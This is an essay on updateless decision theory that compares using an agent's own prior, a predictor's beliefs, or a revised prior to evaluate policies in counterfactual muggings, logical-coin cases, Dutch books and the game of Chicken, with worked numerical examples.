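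Another commenter argued that a logical coin makes Omega's own algorithm part of the problem. The result of a physical coin toss doesn't depend on what Omega knows or wants, whereas Omega's choice of a digit of pi fixes the result. The agent may have no idea whether the millionth digit is odd, but if Omega went through the digits until it found an even one, the agent has no chance of winning. The commenter would pay if Omega had used a fair coin to decide whether to reward an odd digit or an even one, even if the answer looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

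Someone tested this with a stranger case, in which Omega rewards the agent if the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. Omega picked these numbers for silly reasons involving people's ten fingers and the position of letters in the alphabet. The commenter answered that if they could verify that Omega had no other reason, they would assign the reward a probability of 0.3. Nobody could use such a deal to drain money from them, because Omega had no chance to pick a losing question on purpose.

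On this account, the agent should ask how likely Omega's procedure was to arrive at a question on which the agent wins. If Omega had not yet worked out the digit when it chose the question, this probability may well match Omega's belief at the time. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* came close to making this a general rule. Suppose Omega asks the agent for a dollar and says that it would have paid the agent $100 if the second prime number had been 4, provided the agent would otherwise have given it the dollar. The commenter thought the agent should work out how Omega came to choose that statement, using the agent's real ignorance of the state Omega started from, rather than pretend not to know the second prime.

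Someone replied by asking what could justify using Omega's beliefs, since doing so might lead the agent to accept deals that are bad for it. The commenter then conceded the point about the second prime, but maintained that if Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers deals on those, the agent certainly shouldn't pay, even if it can't tell whether the statements are true.

This case is convincing, and some arithmetic shows why. Let the agent lose $1 if the statement is false and win $2 if it is true, and let s be its probability that Omega searched for a false one. If Omega chose fairly, the statement is true half the time. The policy of paying is then worth

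(1 − s)(0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) − s = 0.5 − 1.5s

and the agent should pay only if s is below one third. An agent that looked only at the statement would miss this and value the deal at 50 cents. But s is the agent's own probability, and someone who holds the own-prior view would do the same calculation. Omega's method of choosing statements is a fact about the world, and evidence about it changes what the deal is worth. The example does nothing to show that the agent should defer to Omega where the two of them disagree for other reasons.

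### How much to forget

If the agent has to set aside some of what it knows about arithmetic, it needs to know how much. *Two Types of Updatelessness* raises this question with a mugging that depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime. The agent could use many rules of thumb about primes to judge the gamble, and it isn't obvious where it should stop.

The stopping point can change the answer more than once. Suppose Omega picks a random number near 10^100. If the number is prime, Omega will pay the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid $100 had the number not been prime. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, and paying is again worthwhile only if the probability of a prime exceeds 1/101, or 0.990%.

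| What the agent takes into account | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 0.434% | −$56 |
| Its size, and that it is odd | 0.869% | −$12 |
| Its size, that it is odd, and that 3 does not divide it | 1.303% | +$32 |
| A full test, which shows that it is not prime | 0 | −$100 |

The agent's own history gives different answers depending on when the agent stops calculating. It refuses if it stops after the first or second step, pays if it stops after the third, and refuses if it finishes. Suppose that Omega had looked only at the last digit, a 7, when it settled on the deal. That digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors and puts Omega's probability at 1.086%. By Omega's beliefs, paying is then worth about $10, so the predictor's-beliefs view gives a definite answer, which is to pay.

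Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* makes the stopping point adjustable. A logical inductor runs for a short time, f(n), and uses the beliefs it has by then to pick a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the conclusions the inductor will reach after a longer time, n. Because the agent chooses early, it doesn't have to forget things later to get back to a prior. With a logical coin, such an agent pays as long as the coin is too hard to compute in time f(n), because paying has the higher expected value before the inductor knows the digit.

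The result then depends on f. If f(n) is too long, the digit is already known at the early stage, and the agent picks a policy of refusing. If it is too short, the market's prices are still close to nonsense, and the agent may pick a policy that has little to do with the problem. Demski accepts this trade-off. An agent that wants to pay on coins that are easier to compute must choose its policy earlier, which means taking wilder possibilities seriously. He calls the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to set f, and he would be surprised if one existed.

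One reader suggested getting round the difficulty by adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Someone replied that each extra stage better protects the agent against learning something it should ignore, but also gives more control to a stage with very little information. They thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent could pick the right amount of knowledge in advance only if it already knew what it was going to learn or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Another reader proposed that the agent look for muggings at the start of its reasoning and settle its answer as soon as it finds one. But the market's first prices are too inaccurate for the agent to recognise a mugging.

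### The predictor as a stopping point

Two of Demski's other examples suggest a less arbitrary way to set f. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what is in the opaque box. An agent that does this before choosing a policy will take both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. Demski's method does well if f(n) is short enough for the predictor to reproduce the early stage. The predictor can then work out which policy the agent settles on and respond to it, so the agent chooses at that stage to take one box. The predictor's computing power therefore sets an upper limit on how long the agent should think before choosing a policy.

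In the other example, someone builds an agent to plant flowers, examines its code, and runs it only if they predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy after working out that it exists, it has no reason to plant any. It has to choose before it learns the creator's decision, so again another party determines the latest point at which it can choose.

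The general argument is that an agent should choose its policy from the state of knowledge in which the predictor can still respond to the choice. Choosing earlier discards useful knowledge for no benefit, and choosing later uses knowledge that the predictor's response can't take into account. Unlike the agent's beliefs at age twenty, this state of knowledge is connected to the reason policies matter in the problem, which is that the predictor responds to them.

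The examples support the stopping point better than they support using the predictor's probabilities. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases in which an updateless agent benefits in the situation it faces from cases in which some other possible version of it benefits. Agent Simulates Predictor is the first kind. The agent that takes one box finds a million dollars in it, whatever probabilities anyone started with, so it only needs to choose at the right time. Counterfactual mugging is the second kind, so the agent also needs a weight for heads. The predictor's computing power limits how long the agent can think, but it doesn't determine that weight.

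*Doubts about Updatelessness* contains the most exact account of where to stop. The predictor asks what the agent would do if some fact were different, and it keeps other facts the same in the world it imagines. The post's claim is that the agent should learn as much as it can about the facts the predictor keeps the same, and only then choose a policy for those it varies. In its example, a first bit predicts a second bit with 75% reliability, and the mugging concerns the second. The agent wins $2 if the second bit is 1, provided it would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. Suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that ignores it and always pays expects 50 cents. An agent that looks, and pays only when the first bit is 1, expects

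0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625

This works only if the first bit stays the same in the world Omega imagines. If Omega changes it to match the second bit, the agent that looks will never earn the reward, and it should choose its policy before looking.

The general proof is short. Let x be the facts that the predictor keeps the same, let y be those it varies, and let R(π, y) be the payoff of a policy π. Then

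Σ P(x) · max over π of E_P[R(π, y) | x] ≥ max over π of Σ P(x) · E_P[R(π, y) | x]

because the policy that is best for each x does at least as well there as any single policy chosen for all of them. Good's result about free information, which fails for counterfactual mugging as a whole, therefore holds for this part of what the agent can learn.

So if Omega keeps the market chart the same when it imagines a marble of the other colour, the agent should take the chart into account and ignore only the colour. But both sides of the inequality use P, the agent's own prior, so the case the predictor imagines determines only which facts the agent should learn from, not the probabilities. At the urn, the resulting weight is the agent's probability of red given the chart, which equals Omega's 0.6 only if the evidence leads the agent to agree with Omega.

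Forgetting can also be seen as choosing which version of oneself to follow. An agent that sets aside what it knows about a coin lets a more ignorant version of itself decide, and there are many such versions. It has to pick one for some reason other than the decision it expects that version to make, since otherwise its present knowledge would still determine the decision. A comment under *In defense of open minded UDT* describes updateless choice as coordination between possible versions of an agent. Coordination gets harder as the versions become less alike, so the commenter expects an agent to make many local commitments with versions similar to it. This counts against going all the way back to complete ignorance.

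The agent could also rely only on what it and the predictor both know, and each knows the other knows. This shared knowledge excludes the bit in Garrabrant's problem but includes the rules of the game, and the predictor can use it to reconstruct the agent's choice. That is enough for the known-bit problem, as long as the agent and the predictor would both give the bit even odds without further evidence. In the urn problem, shared knowledge includes the market chart and the terms of the deal, but it doesn't settle whether red has a probability of 0.3 or 0.6, so the agent would still need another way to choose the probability.

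Other commenters under *In defense of open minded UDT* doubted that any stopping point works everywhere. One argued that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, because it could be in an environment where learning anything at all, including which beliefs it endorses, leaves it worse off. An agent can use a predictor's state of knowledge as a guide once it knows which predictor it is dealing with, but not while it is still deciding how to reason in general. Another commenter would have the agent keep a fixed prior about physics but learn freely about logic, a rule that can be defined without a predictor. But an AI that followed this rule would turn down the $4,950 bet on the digit of pi, and would have reason to write a successor that reasons differently.

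### Which moment's beliefs

As in the urn example, the predictor's beliefs change when it learns the result. In Nesov's problem, Omega needs to predict the agent's behaviour only if the coin lands heads, and it asks for money only if the coin lands tails.

| Moment | Omega's probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| At the prediction, after Omega has seen heads | 1 | $10,000 |
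| At the request, after Omega has seen tails | 0 | −$100 |

An agent that uses Omega's beliefs at the time of the request will refuse to pay, and one that uses Omega's beliefs at the time of the prediction will make the opposite mistake. Omega is by then certain of heads, so the agent would pay however unlikely heads had been. If the coin had only one chance in a million of landing heads, the agent would adopt the policy of paying and value it at $10,000, although its expected loss is nearly $100. Omega's beliefs before the toss give the right answer, but they match the agent's own, so the agent gains nothing by using Omega's instead.

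The known-bit problem suits the view much better. Garrabrant's predictor receives each bit only after a long delay, so it knows no more about the bit during the prediction than before, and assigns it a probability of one half at both times. This depends on the environment giving the reward without the predictor having to check the bit first. In most of the other problems, Omega has to know the result to carry out its part of the deal.

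With a logical coin, the predictor may never have been uncertain about the outcome. If Omega can calculate a million digits of pi at once, perhaps it was never unsure of the digit it asks about. Its beliefs about the digit are then no use at any time, and one has to look at its beliefs about something earlier, such as which digit it would end up choosing. The commenter who wanted to model Omega's choice of statement recognized that the agent has to delete its knowledge that Omega would ask this particular question, but didn't know how that deletion should work. They also didn't know whether the answer would change if the agent went back further, perhaps to the initial conditions of the universe. Using the predictor's beliefs therefore still leaves open how far back to go, though now in Omega's history instead of the agent's.

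Omega's imagined world contains another set of beliefs. To predict what the agent would do if the digit were different, Omega has to imagine an agent that has checked the digit and got the wrong answer. One commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the problem isn't well defined, because an agent that calculates correctly never gets that answer. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes what may happen if Omega goes ahead anyway. Omega finds the places where the agent computes the digit, changes the results, and runs the agent from there. Some agents compute the digit in roundabout ways that Omega will miss, so they still believe the true value. Two agents with the same policy can then get different rewards because they do their arithmetic differently. The post calls the problem unfair for this reason, and compares Omega's changes to tampering with the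 agent's prior. Omega doesn't hold the altered beliefs and the agent never would, and they affect the reward only through Omega's response.

### How the agent could know the predictor's beliefs

An agent can use the predictor's probabilities only if it can learn them. An honest Omega might announce them, or the agent might be able to read Omega's code. If the problem uses a fair coin or a verifiably fair choice of digit, the procedure determines the probabilities. Otherwise the agent has to infer what Omega knew from what Omega could have worked out, which is harder than it seems.

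A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a small formal model that illustrates the problem. The agent can find short proofs, the predictor can find medium-length proofs, and settling the logical coin requires a long proof. The agent loses $100 if the coin is true and the agent pays. It gets $10,000 if the coin is false and the predictor can prove that, if the coin were true, the agent would pay. For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would receive in the two cases, adds the two amounts, and chooses the action with the highest total. This gives the two cases equal weight. The participant chose this weighting by hand, so the model is neutral between the agent's beliefs and the predictor's.

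The agent pays. It can prove that paying loses 100 and gains 10,000, for a total of 9,900. It would refuse only if it could prove that refusing does better, which means proving that the predictor would reward it anyway. The predictor would give that reward only if it could prove that the agent pays if the coin is true. But if the agent refused, the predictor could also prove that by simulating it. Together, these two proofs would give a medium-length proof that the coin is false, which the setup rules out.

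The agent can't follow this last step, because it can't prove that the coin is hard. For all it can prove, the predictor may have a proof that the coin is false. Anything follows from a false premise, so the predictor could then prove that a true coin implies payment by any agent, and it would also reward agents that refuse to pay. The model's author took this to be the main problem with logical coins. An agent too weak to settle the coin also can't show that the predictor is unable to settle it. A reply suggested that a logical inductor could guess that the coin is hard, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography, and could give some probability to the predictor having settled it. If the agent couldn't even guess that the coin is hard, the reply added, it would be right to treat the coin as possibly easy.

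This is a sensible solution, but it makes the predictor's-beliefs view depend on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is unsure of Omega's probability has to average the possible values, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the agent at the urn thinks that Omega's probability of red, before Omega looked, was either 0.6 or 0.2. If the agent is 80% sure of the higher figure, the average is 0.52 and the policy of paying is worth +40. If it considers the two figures equally likely, the average is 0.4 and the policy is worth −200. The agent therefore pays in the first case and refuses in the second, even though Omega's beliefs are the same in both.

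## The objection that bad deals look attractive

Suppose Omega honestly announces its probability of heads, so the agent can use that number to weight its payoffs. The main objection to the predictor's-beliefs view is that doing so would be foolish whenever the agent has good reason to think the number is wrong.

Take Nesov's stakes, a cost of $100 and a reward of $10,000, but with a different coin. The agent has owned this coin for years and has seen it land heads about once in a thousand tosses, so its prior for heads is 0.001. Omega has never examined the coin and gives heads 0.5. The policy of paying is still worth 10,100h − 100, where h is the weight on heads:

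By the agent's prior: 10,100 × 0.001 − 100 = −$89.90

By Omega's beliefs: 10,100 × 0.5 − 100 = +$4,950

The agent refuses if it uses its own prior and pays if it uses Omega's beliefs. Those beliefs don't affect how the coin lands. If the agent is right about the coin, then over a thousand rounds of paying it would, on average, receive one reward of $10,000 and make 999 payments of $100, for a net loss of $89,900.

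Nesov's original problem stipulates a fair coin, which hides this difficulty. A commenter under *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* observed that caring equally about the two possible worlds makes sense if the problem specifies it, but that otherwise we don't know where the equal weights come from. With the agent's old coin, the weights are equal only because Omega has never looked at it.

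Ordinary expected utility reasoning has a related weakness. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern discusses a deal that seems worthless but that an agent accepts anyway, because a large enough payoff can outweigh a very low probability. Someone could exploit an agent that uses the predictor's beliefs by promising only a modest reward, as long as the predictor thought the reward was likely.

### Two predictors and one coin

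The loss of $89.90 depends on the agent's prior, and a defender of the predictor's-beliefs view may not accept that prior as a standard. But a pair of deals can produce a loss that doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

Predictors A and B each offer the agent a deal on the same coin toss. A assigns heads a probability of 0.6, and will pay the agent 900 on heads if it predicts that the agent would hand over 1,000 on tails. B assigns heads a probability of 0.4, and will pay the agent 900 on tails if it predicts that the agent would hand over 1,000 on heads. Each predictor responds only to what the agent would do in its own deal.

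| | Heads | Tails | Value by the offerer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's deal | +900 | −1,000 | 0.6 × 900 − 0.4 × 1,000 = +140 |
| B's deal | −1,000 | +900 | 0.6 × 900 − 0.4 × 1,000 = +140 |
| Both deals | −100 | −100 | |

An agent that judges each deal by the beliefs of the predictor who offers it will accept both and lose 100 however the coin lands. An agent with a single weight h won't accept both. A's deal is worth 1,900h − 1,000 to it, which is positive only if h is above 10/19, or about 0.526. B's deal is worth 900 − 1,900h, which is positive only if h is below 9/19, or about 0.474.

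A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a statement and its denial. It is willing to pay 51 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, so it spends $1.02 to receive exactly $1.

A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by the amount it pays out if it wins. The standard theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that if a set of betting quotients breaks the axioms of probability, then some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If the quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to either side, at least when the number of bets is finite.

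The theorem applies here because a policy of paying is equivalent to accepting a bet, as *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out for a digit of pi. A's deal is a bet that costs 1,000 and returns 1,900 on heads, and B's deal is the same bet on tails. The agent uses 0.6 for heads in one deal and 0.6 for tails in the other, which can't both be right for one toss because they add up to 1.2. The agent would have paid almost 1,140 for each bet, so A and B together could have taken nearly 380 from it. In general, the sure loss can approach the stake multiplied by the difference between the two predictors' beliefs, so any disagreement between the predictors makes a sure loss possible.

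The example of A and B is new, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Should we agree?*, discusses a similar one, in which two people give the same claim different probabilities. Each can accept a bet that looks good by their own beliefs, and the pair then loses money for certain. He credits the result to Ryder (1981) and Gillies (1991). It isn't obvious why either person should mind a loss to the pair, and Pettigrew does not expect the argument to work for every group. Sworn enemies, for instance, are unlikely to aim at the greatest total for the two of them, and some groups have no means of reaching agreement. Neither exception applies to an agent that borrows one belief from A and another from B, because it bears both losses itself and can stop borrowing whenever it likes.

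A single predictor can't cause a sure loss this way at any one moment, because its beliefs are then ordinary probabilities and the converse theorem applies. But a predictor whose beliefs changed could offer A's deal on Monday and B's on Tuesday. An agent that uses its own probabilities can also lose money like this when bad news arrives between two bets. That loss doesn't show that the agent is irrational, because nobody could have planned it on Monday without knowing the news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a loss that someone can set up just by examining the agent's beliefs and values from one that requires superior knowledge of the facts. With A and B, a middleman who knows the agent's rule and the two predictors' opinions can arrange the loss without knowing anything about how the coin will land.

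Being open to a Dutch book may still do an agent little harm. It might never meet a clever middleman, and Hájek points out that the same inconsistency can lead to a sure gain. If A and B each offered 1,000 against 900, the agent would accept both deals and be certain to win 100. But this gives it no advantage over an agent with a single weight, which would accept whichever of those deals it thought favourable and, by that weight, would also expect to gain at least 100.

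Pettigrew also doubts that one bad sequence of bets proves much, since the same beliefs might lead to good enough results in other decisions to make up for it. He instead uses Levinstein's average over all the decisions an agent might face, and the disagreeing pair still does worse. If A and B offer the agent the same range of deals, then under the Brier score, using 0.6 for A's deals and 0.4 for B's gives a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Using 0.5 for both gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

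This counts against judging each deal by its own predictor's beliefs, even for an agent that never meets a Dutch book, but it gives much less support to using the agent's own prior. Only weights between about 0.49 and 0.51 do better than the borrowed pair on both heads and tails. An agent that used its own prior of 0.3 for every deal, for example, would have a penalty of 0.98 if the coin landed heads. The comparison would also fail if predictors made better offers to agents that adopted their beliefs.

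### A predictor made to order

A and B could have formed their opinions innocently, but someone who wanted the agent's money could build a predictor to hold whatever belief makes an offer look good. Suppose the builder wants the agent to pay $100 on tails in return for only $1 on heads. The threshold C/(R + C) is 100/101, or about 0.990, so the builder makes a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.999. The policy of paying is worth 0.999 × $1 − 0.001 × $100, or about +$0.90, by the predictor's beliefs, but −$49.50 if the coin is fair.

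The builder could remove nearly all the tails from the record of past tosses that the predictor reasons from. The predictor could still be honest, reason correctly from that record, and forecast the agent well. If the predictor doesn't know about the missing tails, an agent that evaluates the deal by its beliefs has to ignore them, even if the agent knows about them.

If an agent evaluates policies by a predictor's beliefs, someone can make a bad deal over a logical coin look attractive by building a predictor that is bad at arithmetic. *UDT1 01 logical inductors and implicit beliefs* describes an Omega that claims it didn't know whether the third digit of pi was even. Omega had committed to paying $100 if the digit was odd and the agent would have given it $10 had the digit been even. The digit is a 4, so Omega asks for the $10. At even odds, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45.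 The post concludes that the agent might as well keep its money, though it should pay if the deal concerns the trillionth digit.

The post separates these cases by how long the agent may think. An agent can refer the question back to its early beliefs and think about it for a time proportional to the question's length. That is enough time to see that 206,892,346 is even, but far too little to work out the trillionth digit of pi. This rule protects the agent from an Omega built to be ignorant, because it doesn't depend on what Omega knows. But the weights now come from the agent's own early beliefs, so the rule belongs to the own-prior view.

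A commenter under the post thought the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant. The agent needed to consider only whether it trusted Omega not to have done the calculation beforehand, and whether Omega would really have paid. This test would detect an Omega that was lying about its ignorance, but not one whose builder had deliberately left the third digit of pi out of its knowledge, because that Omega really is ignorant and might well have paid.

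### When the predictor wants to win

Most of the predictors so far have been generous. Nesov's Omega expects to lose $4,950 to every agent that would pay, and A and B each expect to lose 140. A predictor that wanted to profit would make different offers, and the objection is much weaker in that case.

In a zero-sum bet, the predictor loses whatever the agent wins. Let X(w) be the agent's payoff in situation w. The predictor's payoff is −X(w), so a self-interested predictor with beliefs Q offers the bet only if

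−Σ Q(w)·X(w) > 0

But then Σ Q(w)·X(w) is negative, so an agent that evaluates the bet by Q refuses it. A self-interested Omega would offer a counterfactual mugging only if its probability of heads were below C/(R + C), and an agent using Omega's probability would refuse it for the same reason.

Such an agent never accepts a bad zero-sum bet from a self-interested predictor. Unfortunately, it never accepts a good one either. Suppose the agent has studied a coin and correctly gives heads 0.9, while the predictor gives heads 0.5. The predictor offers the agent 90 on heads against 100 on tails. By the predictor's beliefs the bet is worth +5 to the predictor and −5 to the agent, so the agent refuses. By the agent's own probability, the bet is worth

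0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100 = +71

The agent does not benefit from having studied the coin. A poker player who followed this rule would fold a strong hand whenever an opponent underestimated it and bet. So the predictor's-beliefs view makes the agent too timid against a self-interested opponent, although it made the agent too trusting with the 0.001 coin.

A defender could try to keep the view for counterfactual deals and let the agent use its own information for ordinary bets. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* asks for a decision theory with a similar division. It should pay in a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, but calculate the digit if someone offers a straight-up bet on it. (In that proposal, the probabilities for the mugging come from the agent's creators, who lacked the power to calculate the digit.)

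If the probabilities for counterfactual deals come from the predictor, this division allows another sure loss. Suppose the agent assigns heads a probability of 0.9 and the predictor again assigns it 0.5. A bookmaker sells the agent an ordinary bet for 88 that returns 100 on heads. The predictor offers the agent 52 on tails, provided the agent would pay 48 on heads. The agent accepts both, because the bet has an expected value of +2 under its own probabilities and the predictor's deal has an expected value of +2 under the predictor's. On heads, the agent gains 12 from the bookmaker and pays the predictor 48. On tails, it loses 88 to the bookmaker and receives 52 from the predictor, so it loses 36 either way.

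It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of deal apart. A commenter under *In defense of open minded UDT* pointed out that a bet is a sort of counterfactual mugging. Each side agrees to pay if it loses because the other would have paid in the opposite case. If nobody can enforce the bet, the loser is in much the same position as the agent that Omega asks for $100.

Self-interest also protects the agent only when the agent uses the beliefs of whoever stands to profit. With a predictor made to order, the builder gets the $100 but the predictor holds the belief of 0.999. If the agent used the builder's beliefs instead, and the builder thought the coin was fair, the agent would value the deal at −$49.50 and refuse. But this requires the agent to work out who is behind each offer, and it doesn't help with an Omega that is sincerely generous and mistaken. In the case of the 0.001 coin, Omega expects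 to lose money on the deal and offers it anyway.

### Who decides that a deal is bad

A defender can reply that the objection begs the question. The deal with the 0.001 coin is bad by the agent's prior, but the dispute is about whether the agent should evaluate deals by that prior. By Omega's beliefs, the policy is worth $4,950, so turning it down would be a mistake.

The objection assumes that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, since this is the most accurate description of reality it can give. *In defense of open minded UDT* attributes this assumption to an imaginary opponent. A commenter disagreed because they weren't sure that priors are subjective. They saw working out what our priors should be as part of philosophy.

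The accusation is fair if the objection rests only on the figure of −$89.90. The ex ante argument for the agent's own prior had the same gap. But the agent's 0.001 is based on a long record of tosses, and a defender of Omega's beliefs should be able to explain why beliefs based on no record are a better guide. The accusation doesn't apply to the sure loss, because losing 100 on heads and 100 on tails is bad by A's beliefs, by B's and by the agent's own.

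Similarly, some policies are better than others under every prior. One example is the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant of counterfactual mugging described on LessWrong and suggested independently by Chris Leong and Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way a coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that never pays gets nothing. Even a person who rejects every prior can see that always paying is better than never paying. They can't rank the policies this way for the 0.001 coin or the urn, because each policy does better in one case and worse in the other.

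A defender can also reply that an agent's own prior makes some strange deals look attractive. *In defense of open minded UDT* imagines worlds run by lizards that reward agents for updating on what they observe. An updateless agent with a broad prior gives such worlds some weight, and continues to do so after finding out that it lives somewhere else, so it may still act to earn the lizards' rewards. A commenter objected that this would have a systematic effect only if lizard worlds outweighed the opposite worlds, where the same behaviour is punished. The post's author conceded that the post had overstated the problem, but still expected many situations in which possibilities that look delusional to us would influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world. This is a real drawback of using an early prior. Still, an agent with one prior, however odd, has a single weight for heads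 and will never agree to both A's deal and B's.

### Judging the deals together

The agent might avoid the sure loss by considering A's and B's deals together. Dutch book arguments usually assume what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay one price for a bet and another price for a second bet, it ought to pay the sum of the two prices for both. The principle isn't always reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might be happy to risk $2 on either of two wagers but unwilling to take both, because they could lose both and have to walk home.

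This person turns down the second wager because the last $2 matter more to them than the first $2. The payoffs in A's and B's deals are in units of utility, which already account for this, so the agent needs another reason to refuse the pair. It can add up the payoffs and see that it would lose 100 by agreeing to both. But it then has to choose between the remaining policies, whose values depend on the weight it gives heads.

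| Policy | Value by A's beliefs (0.6) | Value by B's beliefs (0.4) | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay A only | +140 | −240 | −50 |
| Pay B only | −240 | +140 | −50 |
| Pay both | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Paying only A is the best policy by A's beliefs, paying only B is best by B's, and paying neither is best at even odds. The instruction to use the predictor's beliefs doesn't determine which column to follow when there are two predictors. The agent could average their opinions, but it would have to decide for itself how much to trust each one. It should pay whichever predictor's opinion it gives more than about 63% of the weight, and pay neither if neither opinion gets that much.

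The same problem arises with predictors that the agent never meets. To weigh muggers against anti-muggers such as No-mega, as in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, the agent needs one set of probabilities that covers both. It can't get them from the predictors, because each predictor knows that it exists when it makes its prediction. An agent that used Omega's beliefs would choose a policy of paying, while one that used No-mega's would choose a policy of refusing. Judging deals jointly prevents the sure loss only if the agent uses the same weights for all of them. When predictors disagree, those weights can't match all of their beliefs.

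A more cautious proposal is that the agent should copy the predictor's ignorance but not its errors. This doesn't help with the 0.001 coin, since Omega gives heads 0.5 only because it has never seen the record of past tosses. An agent that copies this ignorance sets the record aside. If it would then give heads 0.5, it pays, and it can expect to lose $89.90 if the record is a good guide to the coin. The proposal is equally vulnerable to the builder who hides the tails, since the resulting predictor is ignorant but doesn't reason badly. The sure loss can also return if A and B disagree because they have seen different evidence. Copying A's ignorance for one deal and B's for the other can again give the agent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that it agrees to both deals and loses 100. The proposal protects the agent only from predictors that reason badly from what they know or that started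 with a bad prior.

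## The case for a revised prior

An agent with a single set of weights will never accept both A's deal and B's, but its weights may still be poor. Its first prior may rest on a confusion it has since cleared up, or omit something it hadn't thought of. On the revised-prior view, the agent should evaluate policies by the prior it now thinks it should have started with.

In the version of the urn problem where Omega's reward is 1,100 and the payment is 1,000, suppose the agent's prior of 0.3 for red comes from a childhood assumption that red marbles are rare, and it now sees that it never had any grounds for this. If it thinks it should have started from even odds, the value of paying rises from −370 to +50, so it pays. The agent knows the marble is blue, but it doesn't use the colour to revise its prior. If it did, the probability of red would fall to 0.

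### A possibility Alice hadn't thought of

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, develop the view for agents that have failed to conceive of a possibility, as when a player learns halfway through a board game that it has a rule she had never heard of. They call such a discovery awareness growth. It is more likely to cause trouble for an agent that commits early, because that agent has had less time to think. But agents can face pressure to commit early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems could rush into bad commitments for this reason.

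In this version of Chicken, a predictor moves first, by daring or swerving, and Alice sees the move before making her own. A normal predictor knows her policy in advance. It swerves if she would dare whatever it did, and it dares if she would swerve in response to a dare. The predictor may instead be "crazy", in which case it always dares. Alice gets −10 if both dare and crash, −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares when it swerves. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

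| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving in response to a dare is better if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects 0 from always daring, so she commits to it. Then the predictor dares, which her picture of the game ruled out, and she considers for the first time that a predictor might be crazy.

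A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan and dare. This is consistent over time, but it ignores a possibility that Alice now takes seriously. The plan may also not be well defined, since a newly discovered rule could forbid the action it prescribes. An open-minded agent asks what prior it now thinks it should have given the two types at the start, had it thought of both. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. If Alice thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, her revised p is 1/2, always daring is worth −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues think it would be slightly more realistic for her to consider how processes such as evolution shape the opponents she might meet.

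Revising a prior in this way differs from updating it. An updating Alice would see that daring now leads to a crash and would swerve whatever her prior was. An open-minded Alice whose revised p is 0.05 still dares, because always daring is worth −0.5 and the other policy is worth −1. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the predictor facing her must be crazy, and she crashes. Anyone who dislikes paying Omega after seeing tails will dislike this result too.

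It is less clear how Alice should arrive at p. Under a popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, an agent preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. Macé and colleagues report objections to it as a general rule, since thinking of something new can be relevant to how likely the old possibilities are. The rule also doesn't help Alice, because she had only one type of predictor in mind and the rule allows any probability for the new one. Macé and colleagues would like agents to have principles that they can revise and that yield a prior for any list of possibilities, but admit that suitable principles may not exist. A further difficulty is that Alice thought of crazy predictors only because she seemed to be facing one. She has to estimate how likely they were at the outset without letting the dare raise her estimate.

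### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor may know that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. It then has a reason to dare, because daring makes her think of them. Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something and the agent's new policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one.

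If Alice's revised p is above 1/10, she can't be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, because she has to choose one response to a dare without knowing which type of predictor has dared. If she dares, she deters normal predictors but loses 10 against a crazy one. If she swerves, she loses only 1 against a crazy predictor but gives normal predictors a reason to dare. If p is below 1/10, always daring is both ex ante optimal and unexploitable. More generally, the conflict arises when an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's policy in the adversary's favour, and the new policy leaves the agent worse off against that adversary but is still the best across all the cases the agent might have faced.

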